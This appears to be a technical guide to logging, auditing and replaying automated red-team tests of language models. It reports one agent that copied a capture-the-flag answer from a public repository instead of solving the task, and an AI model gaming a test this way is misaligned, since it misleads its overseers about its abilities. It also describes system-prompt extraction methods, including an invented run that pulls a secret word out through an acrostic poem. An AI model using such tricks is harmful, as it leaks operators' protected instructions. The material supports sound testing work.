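# Records of Automated AI Red-Team Attacks: Logging, Replay and Audit Trails

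## Automated red-team tests and the records they leave

In a red-team test, people or software attack a system to find its failures. According to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, and AI developers now use it to look for harmful outputs, leaks of private data and other faults in their models. In an automated red-team test, software, often a language model, carries out the attacks. Each run of the test, from its starting configuration to its end, leaves a record of what the attacking software tried and how the system responded. Often nobody watches the run, so anyone who later wants to know how an attack succeeded has to work from the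 record.

An automated red-team test has four parts. The attacker is the model, agent or algorithm that chooses and carries out the attack steps. An agent is a language model that can act, for instance by running commands and reading their results over many steps. The target is the model, application or simulated network under attack. The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. The harness is the software that connects the attacker, target, tools and judge, and writes the log.

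The judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, is the part of a red-team test that readers of the results most easily overlook. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write it as a function J that takes the target's response R and the harmful prompt P and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. J can be a person, a program that searches the response for a given string, or another language model. Testers want the verdict an ideal expert would give, which J often approximates poorly. An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successful, so errors in J carry over into the rate. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found AI judges in over half of the tools that could run tests. None of the tools had explicit infrastructure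 for human scoring, and their documentation gave no guarantees about the reliability of the AI scores.

### Two arrangements

In one common arrangement, an attacker model exchanges messages with a target model to test how well the target resists attack. *Multi-Turn Attacks*, a page in the documentation for Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT, describes the simplest version. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge assesses the response. This repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit on turns.

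When testers have an AI agent attack a practice network, they are measuring the agent's ability rather than the network's security. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which human security specialists also play in competitions. The organisers build a vulnerable program, file or machine and place a short string of text, the flag, where a contestant should be able to reach it only by finding and exploiting the weakness. A very simple program can then judge an attempt by comparing the submitted string with the flag. *Cybench* (2024) gave agents 40 professional-level tasks from four such competitions. Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, ran ten challenges on isolated virtual machines and also gave partial credit for intermediate checkpoints, so an agent that got most of the way in scored higher than one that made no progress.

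### From typed prompts to agents

In much of the early red-teaming of language models, people typed the prompts. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six industry exercises, whose teams were subject-matter experts, crowdworkers or, in some cases, language models. Some testers with limited time kept returning to whichever topic yielded harmful outputs most easily and avoided harder ones. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one exercise, but for three of the six exercises, no specific examples of harmful behaviour became public.

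Tools such as PyRIT let testers write code that used one model to attack another, but a person still had to choose the attacks and assemble the pipeline. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that does that work too. An operator describes a goal in plain language, and the agent selects from more than 45 attack strategies, runs them, has a judge score the results and compiles the findings. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, one operator went from 68 goals to 674 executed attacks in roughly three hours when testing Llama Scout, which Meta released in April 2025. That is about one attack every 16 seconds, too fast for a person to read along.

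The company that built the agent reported a success rate of 85%. A single Kimi model from Moonshot AI served as both attacker and judge, and nobody has formally compared the agent with expert human testers. Help Net Security cautions that some of the hundreds of automated findings may be scoring errors. A person has to read what the two models wrote to separate those errors from real weaknesses.

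### A run with a secret word

Gandalf, a harmless public password game, shows how the parts work together. A language model holds a password, and players try to get the model to reveal it. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) reproduces the instruction used at most levels, which gives the model the password and forbids it to reveal it to the other player. Microsoft's *Creating Custom Targets* shows how PyRIT plays the game automatically. After each reply, the judge picks out anything that looks like the password and submits it to the game, which confirms or rejects it. If the guess is wrong, the attacker tries again using information from the previous round.

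In an invented run of the same kind, the target is a chatbot whose system prompt (its operator's standing instructions) contains the secret word HERON and an order never to reveal it. The attacker is a second language model that tries to get the word in at most five messages. The judge uses a model to read each reply and propose any word the reply seems to give away, and a program to check that word against HERON.

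The attacker starts by writing a plan. It will pose as the organiser of the game and, if that fails, try some kind of word puzzle. In its first message, it claims to be the organiser and to need the word to check the set-up. The chatbot declines. The attacker notes that urgency might help, and in its second message it adds that the game begins in ten minutes. The chatbot declines again, in almost the same words.

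The attacker now drops the organiser story. It writes that the chatbot seems to be blocking requests for the word and might not recognise the word in another form. Its third message is a request for a five-line poem about a river in which the first letters of the lines spell the secret. The chatbot writes a poem whose lines begin with H, E, R, O and N. The judge model reads the first letters and proposes HERON, the program confirms the match, and the harness stops the run and marks it a success.

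The plan and the notes between the messages are the attacker's chain of thought, the text a model produces as reasoning before it answers or acts. The third message timed out on its way to the chatbot and the harness resent it, but neither model's output mentions this. The poem was the answer to the resent message.

### Transcript, log, attack record and audit trail

People in the field often use several words interchangeably for the record of such a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for example, gives "trace" and "trajectory" as other names for the transcript. Distinguishing the terms is useful because the written record can differ from what happened.

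The trajectory is the sequence of decisions, actions and responses in a run. In the secret-word run, it includes the timeout and the attacker model's internal processing when it chose a poem, whether or not they were recorded. The transcript is the readable record of the trajectory. It contains the messages, the recorded reasoning, and any tool calls with their outputs. For the secret-word run, it would fit on a page and contain the plan, the notes, three messages and three replies, but probably not the timeout.

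A log is more general. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks. The harness in the secret-word run would write a line for each event as it occurred, recording the time of every request, the failed delivery, the second sending and the judge's three verdicts. An engineer would discover from the log that the harness had sent the last message twice.

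The attack record combines the transcript with the configuration, the model versions, the state of the environment and the judge's decisions. For the secret-word run, it includes at least the exact system prompt, the versions of both models, the limit of five messages and the instructions to the judge. Without these, a reader can see that a chatbot gave away a word, but not which chatbot it was or what its operator had told it to do.

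An audit trail is an attack record kept so that an independent party can check its origin, order, completeness and integrity. NIST's entry for *audit trail* calls for a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation, from inception to result. In clinical research, where a quietly altered figure can do great harm, the definition in the international guideline ICH E6(R3), reproduced in ACRP's *Audit Trail*, requires the trail to show initial entries and later changes, who made them, when and, where applicable, why. In computerised systems, the trail should also be secure, computer-generated and timestamped.

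The tester in the secret-word run might delete the line about the timeout because it looks untidy, or play the game four times and file only the run that succeeded. In either case, the remaining log may raise no suspicion. An audit trail has to let an outsider discover the deletion and notice that three runs are missing. Adding detail does not turn a log into an audit trail if the tester keeps it on her own laptop and can edit it at will.

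### What a winning prompt and a score leave out

The shortest possible report of the secret-word run would contain only the request for a poem and the word "success". It would omit the two refusals, which show that the chatbot resisted one kind of approach. The developer would want to preserve that resistance when fixing the other weakness. The report would also omit the number of tries. The attacker's success rate was one in three if each message is counted, but one in one if each goal is counted. The report would also leave out the judge. A simpler judge that searched the reply for the string HERON would have found nothing in the poem and marked the same run a failure.

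In Microsoft's demonstration of the Gandalf game, the operator told the attacker model to have the password written out with a Z and a space between the letters, and the attacker worked that into a plea for help. The target garbled the spelling, then stated the password in the next sentence. The judge's note includes the game's comment that this first level had no protection. Someone who kept only the winning prompt and the score might wrongly conclude that the spelling trick defeats a guarded chatbot. The printed report contains the full conversation, which makes the mistake easy to catch, but it leaves out the name of the model that wrote the prompt and all of that model's reasoning.

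Capture-the-flag tests usually keep only the flag and the score, so the record doesn't show how the agent got the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used step-by-step traces to reconstruct this for 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of these, the traces showed an executed attack. For another 10.9%, the agent had worked out the flag in its reasoning, and human reviewers confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, but ordinary scoring still counts them as solved.

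Most of the unsupported cases had simple explanations. In 151, the flag was exposed where the agent could read it, and in 17 the agent recalled the flag from training or looked it up. In one Cybench task, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target machine. It found the published solution in the competition organisers' public code repository and copied the flag from there, without carrying out any of the intended attack, which the solution described in full.

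When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an executed attack, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%, and the ranking of the models changed. They also tested whether a keyword check on the command that first produced the flag could replace reading the full trace. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the supported recoveries and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could not tell them apart. Reviewers need the earlier steps because the same command can be part of careful analysis in one run and reveal the flag by luck in another.

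These figures contain some error because a language model had to infer where in each trace the real exploit occurred. Security researchers who re-judged a sample of 92 without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the cases without a demonstrated exploit. The exact shares could therefore shift somewhat, but a flag and a score would still be an inadequate record.

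### Four questions a record should answer

Feffer and colleagues suggest that planners of a red-team exercise ask beforehand whether others could reconstruct or reproduce it. For a single run, the question is whether others could tell what the attacker tried and why, what happened, and what someone concluded from it.

The prompts and commands show what the attacker tried, provided that the record includes the failures, which it may not. Microsoft describes one attack strategy in which the harness rolls back the attacker's memory after a refusal and lets the attacker try a different approach. A file that held only the final conversation might then not show that the target had ever refused.

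A reader needs the target's responses, and often the state of the environment, to establish what happened. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent's claim to have broken into a practice server likewise needs to be checked against the state of the server.

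The main evidence for why the attacker chose a step is its chain of thought, such as the note that the chatbot might not recognise the word in another form. The model certainly wrote this, but the log is not enough to determine whether the note describes what actually led the model to ask for a poem.

The conclusion includes the judge's verdict and people's interpretation of it. After the secret-word run, one engineer might report that the chatbot cannot keep a secret. Another might report that this version of the chatbot, under this system prompt, refused two appeals from a supposed organiser but revealed the word after one request for a poem. The three messages support the second report but are far too little evidence for the first. Readers can check this only if the record keeps the conclusion together with the messages.

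## What a complete attack record contains

A tester can decide whether a field belongs in an attack record by asking which questions would be unanswerable without it. For example, if the record of a failed attack omitted the message limit, nobody could tell whether the attacker ran out of approaches to try or reached the limit.

### What each model received

A language model normally keeps nothing between calls, so the harness assembles and sends the whole context each time. The context is a block of text containing the system prompt, the conversation so far, the descriptions of any tools and anything else the operator has added. A person watching the chat may see only part of it.

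TRACE, a framework for auditing AI agents, logs the complete context before each call and the exact request sent to the model's provider. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) used it to measure how much a hidden line of context can change a model's answers. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, each with a fixed set of ten search results. In most trials, the harness inserted one short memory about the user as a hidden message before the question. When the memory named a publisher the user liked to read, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect. An investigator with only the visible questions and answers might notice the shift in sources but couldn't trace it to the memory.

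Attack tools may rewrite a prompt before it reaches the target. PyRIT, for example, can pass a prompt through converters, such as one that translates it into another language. Microsoft's *memory data types* page describes what PyRIT stores, including separate fields for the original prompt, the converted prompt and the converters. Someone who had only the original prompt might think the target refused a question in English when it had received the question in French.

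Replies can change on their way back to the attacker too. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes Nevan, a project that resembles the secret-word run on a much larger scale. An AI agent steered by a researcher tried to extract a random 16-character code from 363 models. When a model revealed the code, the harness replaced it with a placeholder before passing the reply to the agent, so that the agent could not carry the code into another conversation. To explain the agent's next move, an investigator needs the reply as the agent received it.

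### The model, its settings and its surroundings

A provider can change the model behind a name, so Hagar's framework records both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues accessed their target models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, and they warn that the same name may lead to a different version later. If a developer repairs a chatbot and an old attack then fails, the developer needs the reported versions to tell whether the repair worked or the provider had replaced the model.

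When the harness records the model's name also matters. Meridian Labs' *Capturing Transcripts* documents a tool that labels a whole transcript with the model from the final call, unless the user sets the label. If a run switched models halfway, that label would be wrong for the first half, and only the entries for individual calls would show the switch.

Sampling settings control how a model picks among possible next words. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes answers more varied. If the record omits these settings, a reader can't tell whether an attack succeeded through a typical answer or because a setting made unusual answers more likely. A complete record also includes any limit on reply length. Nevan's harness capped each reply at 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A cap can cut off a reply before the secret appears, and a reader who doesn't know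 about the cap might conclude that the model resisted the attack.

PyRIT stores the settings of each component and computes a hash from them, a short string that stays the same unless a setting changes. A tester can check whether two runs had the same set-up by comparing their hashes rather than dozens of values. PyRIT also computes a looser hash that ignores operational details such as the server's address, which helps when the same test runs in several places.

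The record also needs the definitions of the tools the model could use. Hagar cites earlier experiments in which agents chose a tool more often when its description was longer or more positive. An agent that never tried to read a file may have had no tool for it, or one with a poor description, and the list of tool calls would look the same in both cases.

Finally, a complete record includes the state of the environment, meaning its files, services and permissions, before and after the agent ran. *SeClaw* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that tests how agents behave when ordinary tasks expose them to security risks. It runs each test in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, and destroys the container afterwards, so it saves the final state of the workspace and the files the agent produced. Without that copy, a reviewer would have only the agent's own account of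 what it changed.

### What the attacker rejected and how the judge decided

An attacker can drop an idea before or after the target sees it. The attacker model may include a word puzzle in its reasoning but never use it, or the harness may discard a draft message before sending it. The harness may also send the message, receive a refusal and then withdraw the message from the conversation. Only this last case tests the target. If the record doesn't distinguish the three, a developer can't tell whether the target refused a word puzzle or never received one.

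According to *Reading the report* from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, an attacker model sometimes declines to play its role and writes a message saying so. The toolkit's red-team report gives that message its own label because it never went to the target. The report also counts how often the attacker backtracked and how many branches it pruned, but the counts alone don't show what the attacker tried in either case.

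When an agent uses tools, the action it proposes may differ from the one that takes place. In Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an approver can allow, change or reject a tool call before it runs. UK AISI's list of Inspect's entry types, *inspect_ai.event*, includes an approval entry with the original call, the decision and any modified call. An investigator can then tell whether an agent deleted a file or only asked to.

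The record should contain the judge's instructions and version, the exact response it read, its verdict and any explanation. In Nevan, the judge is a program that looks for the exact code in the reply. The system prompt forbade the models to reveal the code by means such as poetry or acrostics, but the program would have missed a code hidden this way, as would a plain search for HERON. Because the researchers kept every response, they or anyone with access could check the responses again with a better judge. If they had kept only the verdicts, they would have to repeat the whole campaign.

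People also correct verdicts after a run. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes an editing function that keeps the original score beside the new one, with the editor's name and reason. Without the original score, nobody could later estimate how often the judge had been wrong.

### Errors, retries, time and cost

A complete attack record separates errors from refusals, because confusing them changes the results. In Nevan, 296 of the 363 models revealed the code, 50 answered without revealing it, and 17 never produced a usable answer, for example because they worked only with audio or were no longer available. The models that leaked the code make up 82% of the whole catalogue but 86% of those that gave a usable answer. If the ledger had stored errors and refusals the same way, 67 models would appear to have resisted instead of 50.

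garak, an open-source scanner that sends collections of test prompts to language models, avoids this confusion with a status number. garak's *Reporting* gives 0 for an attempt that has not gone to the target, 1 for one with a response but no evaluation, and 2 for one with both. A scan that crashes halfway will leave many attempts at 0 or 1, and a tester can exclude them from the success rate.

Retries need their own entries because each one may reach the target. Nevan's harness retried rate-limited requests after waits of 10, 30 and then 60 seconds. Inspect records an identifier and status for every request to most major providers, including retries, so a tester can ask a provider about a specific request. UK AISI's *Tracing* describes a separate trace log for commands that hang and other faults that are hard to find in the main log. A tester who archives only the main log may lose the explanation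 for a stalled run.

Investigators need timestamps to put parallel runs in order and to check whether a change in results coincided with a provider's update. Timestamps also show how fast an attack ran. Nevan's agent, working alone, extracted the code from 59 models in about five and a half hours, or one every five to six minutes. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues left cost outside the scope of their study. Testers also need the number of calls and tokens to compare attackers fairly, since one may have won only because it had more tries.

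### Observations and interpretations

A typed event is a log entry labeled with the kind of event it records, which determines the entry's fields. In Inspect, a tool call entry contains the function, its arguments, its result and any error, while a model call entry contains the input, settings and output. Other types cover approvals, scores, state changes and actions inside the sandbox, the isolated space where an agent's commands run.

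The types matter because a tool's output is an observation of the environment, whereas a model's statement about that output is an interpretation. Suppose an agent on a practice network requests a list of the files in a folder, and the tool returns notes.txt and backup.zip. The agent then writes, "The folder contains a backup of the customer database." Nobody has opened backup.zip, which might contain something else.

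Suppose an agent writes that it has found a customer database, but the tool's output lists only file names that don't mention one. If the harness stores both texts as "message", an analyst who searches the log for "customer database" will find the agent's sentence in the same form as tool output, and may report that the agent located the database. A language model that summarises the run could make the same mistake, and its summary would omit the file names that would expose it. If the harness labels each event by type, the analyst can search only the tool outputs and will find nothing about a database.

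The label also has to identify the real source of the text. Petri is an open-source tool in which an auditor model probes a target model. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor can invent the results of the target's tool calls without running any tool. It can also write the beginning of the target's reply, though this option is off by default. An invented result appears in the target's conversation where a real one would. A record that kept only the conversational roles would attribute the auditor's words to a tool, or even to the target.

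A single action may need several log entries. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes between dispatching an action, its effect on the outside world, and saving its result. A harness can crash after the action takes effect but before the result is saved. If the harness writes only one entry per action, on completion, an agent could change a file on a practice server without leaving a trace in the log.

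### Why the record needs branches

A chat log is a list in which each message follows the one above it, and such a list is nearly enough to record the secret-word run. The table below shows the run as events, and the parent column gives the event that each one directly followed from.

| No. | Parent | Type | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | configuration | harness | System prompt containing HERON, model versions, limit of five messages, judge's instructions |
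| 2 | 1 | reasoning | attacker | Pose as the organiser, then try a word puzzle |
| 3 | 2 | message | attacker | Claims to be the organiser and asks for the word |
| 4 | 3 | reply | chatbot | Declines |
| 5 | 4 | verdict | judge | No word revealed |
| 6 | 4 | reasoning | attacker | Urgency might help |
| 7 | 6 | message | attacker | Adds that the game begins in ten minutes |
| 8 | 7 | reply | chatbot | Declines again |
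| 9 | 8 | verdict | judge | No word revealed |
| 10 | 8 | reasoning | attacker | The chatbot might not recognise the word in another form |
| 11 | 10 | message | attacker | Requests a poem whose first letters spell the secret |
| 12 | 11 | delivery error | harness | First sending times out |
| 13 | 11 | retry | harness | Second sending |
| 14 | 13 | reply | chatbot | Poem with the initials H, E, R, O, N |
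| 15 | 14 | interpretation | judge's model | Proposes HERON |
| 16 | 15 | check | judge's program | HERON matches the secret |
| 17 | 16 | end of run | harness | Success |

Even here, the record branches into events 12 and 13, which have the same parent because the harness sent one message twice. A plain list of requests would make it look as if the attacker had asked for two poems. The last steps also record the judge model's guess separately from the program's check, so a reader can see that the verdict was not based on the guess alone.

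Now suppose the harness removed each refusal from the chatbot's context before the attacker tried again. The attacker would still have both refusals in its own context and could still write the note in event 10. But the chatbot would receive the poem request as the first message of a new conversation, and its final conversation would contain only the system prompt, one request and one poem.

The rollback also changes what the run tests. In the original run, the poem request succeeded against a chatbot with two refusals in its context, and after a rollback it would succeed against a chatbot with none. A single parent column cannot record this, because event 11 would follow event 10 in the attacker's history but event 1 in the chatbot's. The record needs a separate parent column for each model, or some other way to reconstruct each model's context.

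When Petri performs a rollback, the target's conversation returns to an earlier checkpoint while the auditor keeps its full context. Petri's *Transcripts*, which documents an earlier version, describes a log to which the software only adds events. The software records rollbacks, resets and edits as events too, and keeps the abandoned branches. It can rebuild the target's, auditor's and judge's views, as well as a combined view, from the same log. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, a collaboration with UK AISI's red team that builds on Anthropic's original work.

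Caching can also lead an analyst to count one reply as two independent results. To save money, a harness may store a model's reply and reuse it when the same input comes up again, so two branches with the same input would contain the same reply. Meridian Labs changed Petri to cache each branch separately, and Inspect marks any model call answered from a cache.

PyRIT stores branches as separate conversations. It can copy a conversation without its last turn, and the final attack result has a field that links to related conversations. A tester who follows those links can find the refused turns, but someone who exports only the conversation that produced the result will miss them. Similarly, the Meridian Labs tool for capturing transcripts has a "messages" field that contains only the final call's input and output, and a separate "events" field that contains what happened during the run.

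### How current tools divide up a run

PyRIT organizes its records around messages, which suits an attacker that talks to a chatbot. The smallest unit is one piece of a message, such as a text or an image. Each score is linked to a particular piece and includes a rationale, the scorer's configuration and the attacker's objective. The attack result adds the number of turns, the time taken and an outcome, which can be success, failure or "undetermined".

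PyRIT is less suited to testing an agent on a practice network. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT does not natively model an agent's state, authorisation or tool use. Roles and permissions in a PyRIT test are part of a simulated scenario, and no system enforces them. If the attacker tells a model that it has administrator rights and the model replies that it has deleted an account, the record contains only those statements, not evidence that an account was deleted.

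garak's unit is a prompt. garak's *attempt* describes an object that contains one starting prompt, every response to it and a separate conversation history for each response. It also holds the scores from each detector, garak's term for a component that examines responses for signs of failure. The format works well for asking the same question many times, because the repeated answers stay together.

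Inspect's unit is the event, so the same log can hold a conversation, a shell command and a change to a file. It arranges events in a tree of spans, which are labelled stretches of a run. Each span links to its parent, the larger activity that contains it, such as the agent's turn in which a tool call takes place. In the table above, by contrast, the parent is the event that came before. Petri's branches provide that kind of link.

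SeClaw organises its log by steps. Song and colleagues write the log of step *t* as

ℓₜ = (pₜ, uₜ, aₜ, gₜ, vₜ, bₜ)

where p is the prompt or context, u the model's response, a the action the agent chose, g the resulting tool call, v the reply from a simulated service and b an audit record of the exchange. The full trajectory adds the task's configuration, the final output and the saved files. An investigator can go through a step from left to right to find where it went wrong. If the prompt was sound but the action was unsafe, the fault lies with the model. If the action was sound but the service returned a planted instruction, the investigator should look at how the agent handled that instruction in the next step. Song and colleagues call their work preliminary and have not published results for any model, so it remains unclear how much the format helps in practice.

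Nevan's record is the simplest. A local server is the only permitted route between the attacking agent and the targets, and it writes every request and response to a database with a timestamp. Since the agent does not write to this database, the researchers can compare it with the agent's own account. The database, the harness and the transcripts of the agent's sessions are deposited in a private repository, so outsiders need permission to examine them.

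Nevan's headline counts depend on the order in which the techniques were tried. Once a model revealed the code, it left the queue, so each technique's count includes only models that no earlier technique had broken. A reader with only the counts might conclude that an early technique was stronger than a late one. The full ledger shows which models each technique was tried on, so a researcher can correct for this.

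### Whether to log everything

The simplest objection to logging everything is the storage it requires. The harness resends the whole conversation so far with each call, so a naive log stores it again each time. For a run of N equally long turns, the log holds 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 turns. A 200-turn run therefore produces a log of 20,100 turns, about a hundred times the length of the conversation.

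Most of this volume is repetition, which software can remove without losing any of the original text. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses logs more efficiently. UK AISI reports that logs from typical agent tests shrink to about a tenth of their former size, and logs from longer tasks shrink further. The quadratic growth is therefore a weak reason to leave things out of the record.

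Inspect truncates the output in a sandbox event to 100 lines, so if a command printed the flag on any line that was cut, the event would not contain it. For tool calls, Inspect records the size of the output before and after any truncation, so a reader can at least tell that something is missing.

Storing fewer raw requests is easier to justify. By default, Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the provider only for the first few calls to each model and for every call that ends in an error. UK AISI considers this enough to check that the harness sends what it should, without the storage needed to keep every call. That reasoning is sound for faults in how the software formats a request, which usually appear at once, but weaker for faults that arise only in long conversations. A tester who suspects such a fault can set Inspect to log every raw call.

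Secrets and personal data pose a harder problem. The security organisation OWASP, cited by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, warns that system prompts may contain passwords and access keys. An attack that extracts one of these secrets copies it into the target's reply, the attacker's next context, the judge's input and the log, so the most complete record is also the most dangerous if it leaks. For its tests of PyRIT, the Cloud Security Alliance encrypted the stored prompts and responses, and kept its own access keys in a separate vault to prevent leaks.

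Testers can avoid much of the risk by planting an invented secret, as in Nevan, where the code opened nothing. However, this makes the test less realistic. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that a model might guard a credit card number more carefully than a meaningless string, so their results may not carry over. Testers who need real data can replace each sensitive item with a consistent placeholder, such as "customer 14". Unlike deleting the item, this lets a reader follow it through the run.

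Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, and the harness cannot log what it does not receive. The tester should note whether the reasoning was summarized or withheld. Otherwise a reader may mistake a summary for the full text, or assume from an empty reasoning field that the model did not reason.

Selective capture does most harm when the selection depends on the result. Besides its full report, garak writes a hit log that contains only successful attempts. The hit log is useful to a developer who wants a short list of weaknesses to fix, but it can't support a success rate. One of garak's measures, hit@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k responses to a prompt will be a successful attack. For a prompt with n responses, of which c succeeded, the standard estimate is

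hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in five responses, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. garak then averages over all prompts. Suppose a scan sends ten prompts, and two of them succeed once in five responses while the other eight never succeed. The true hit@5 is 20%. The hit log contains only the two successful prompts, and an average over those would be 100%.

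Leaving out images or most raw requests does not distort the results in this way, because the rule applies equally to successes and failures. A tester who sets such a rule before the run and writes it into the record can save a lot of space while losing little. It is most important to keep whatever nobody can obtain again, such as a provider's reply, the time it arrived and the state of a container that the harness is about to destroy. Totals and summaries matter less, since anyone with the original events can recompute them. Jarmak recommends keeping the source record unchanged and deriving every summary from it, because no later revision can restore overwritten material.

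## Replaying an attack and reproducing its result

An engineer who receives the attack record of the secret-word run will want to check the finding before she changes the chatbot. She could do this in several ways, all of which people in the field call replay. Each reruns a different part of the test, so each result means something different.

### Four operations called replay

| Operation | What runs again | Taken from the record | What a success confirms |
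|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | The judge | Every message and reply | The recorded reply counts as a success |
| Resending | The target and the judge | The attacker's messages | The target still fails against those messages |
| Rerunning | The attacker, the target and the judge | The starting configuration | The attacker can find a way in again |
| Resampling | One or more models, from a chosen point | Everything before that point | The outcome can follow from that point |

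Rescoring needs the least computation, because neither the attacker nor the target runs. The engineer gives the stored poem to the original judge or a better one and checks whether the verdict stays the same. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) gave the same 300 prompts and responses to six judges and compared their verdicts with the majority view of three experts. A judge based on string matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while one built on the model Llama-3-70B agreed 90.7% of the time. Rescoring can show that a reported success was a judge's mistake, or find a success that the first judge missed. It can't show whether the chatbot would write such a poem again.

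Resending works well for a one-message attack. In a longer conversation, the recorded messages may stop making sense. The attacker in the secret-word run wrote its second message in response to a refusal. If the chatbot now replied to the first message by asking what the game was, the recorded message about starting in ten minutes would ignore the question. The engineer could avoid this by restoring the conversation up to the second refusal and sending only the request for a poem, but she would then be resampling the chatbot's last reply.

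When the engineer reruns the whole test, the attacker makes its choices again from scratch and may never try a poem. A successful rerun confirms that the attacker can get the word, perhaps by a different route, but a failed one may mean only that the attacker didn't try the approach that worked before.

To resample, the engineer restarts a model from a chosen point in the transcript, with or without edits, and sees what it does next. For example, she could restart the attacker after the second refusal 100 times and count how often it asks for a poem. The count would not measure how likely a run was to reach that point. She needs everything that was in the model's context at that point and, if the attacker is an agent on a practice network, a copy of the network's state then. Investigators also use resampling to study why an agent acted as it did.

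The four operations can give different success rates for the same weakness. Suppose the attacker tries the poem request in 40% of runs, the chatbot reveals the word in half of those, and nothing else works. Rerunning the test will succeed 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, while restoring the conversation and sending the poem request will succeed 50% of the time. Engineers can correctly report either rate, provided they say which operation they used.

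### Replay in a benchmark about buildings

*BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) draws similar distinctions outside red-teaming. Its agents answer questions about sensor readings from buildings, such as which sensor had the highest average in a given month. Software builds the questions and correct answers from archived data, and the paper defines three ways to replay parts of the process.

In selection replay, the software selects the tasks again using the frozen data and rules, to confirm that it gets the same ones. In artifact replay, it recomputes the tool outputs, correct answers and supporting evidence for the selected tasks. In trajectory rescoring, it applies the frozen scoring program to stored messages and tool calls. Kim and Lee rebuilt all 532 tasks this way, and the files matched the released ones byte for byte.

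None of the three modes runs a model again. The exact match shows that others can reconstruct the test, but not that an agent would give the same answers twice. Red-team testers could still use something like selection replay. If a report covers 68 attack goals, an outsider could rerun the selection to check that nobody dropped the goals on which the target did badly.

Kim and Lee's results also show that a rescorer can learn a lot from a full transcript. Of 216 failed runs, 123 had passed the check on the final answer. In 202 of the 216, the linked records exposed at least one failure that check had missed, such as a query about the wrong sensor.

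### How ordinary programs repeat exactly

Software developers have a much stronger form of replay. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that began at Mozilla for debugging the Firefox browser. It relies on processors being mostly deterministic, meaning the same instructions with the same inputs produce the same results. The developer draws a boundary around the program, records every unpredictable input that crosses it, and later reruns the program with the recorded values.

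In rr, the boundary lies between the program and the core of the operating system. The tool records what the operating system returns to the program, such as the contents of a file, and the exact moments at which outside events interrupt the program. Threads could otherwise race to change the same memory, so rr runs one thread at a time and records when it switches. During replay, rr places the recorded file contents in memory instead of opening the file again, and the program follows the same path as before. O'Callahan and colleagues found that rr slowed the workloads they cared about most by less than a factor of two.

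If a tester had run the harness from the secret-word run under rr, rr would have recorded the chatbot's poem as an input because it arrived over the network. On replay, the harness would time out at the same moment, send the message a second time and receive the same poem, without the chatbot running. The tester could see exactly why the harness sent the message twice, but would learn no more about the chatbot than from rescoring. To make the chatbot repeat exactly, someone would have to record the model's server as well, and usually only the provider can do that.

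### Why a hosted model gives different answers

The most familiar source of variation is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different replies.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model performs a huge number of additions for every token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

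*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, attributes different replies to the same prompt to changes in batch size. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The same batch would give the same results each time, but a user can't control how many other people send requests at the same moment, so the reply depends partly on how busy the server is. Many engineers instead blame the processor's parallel cores, which may finish in an unpredictable order.

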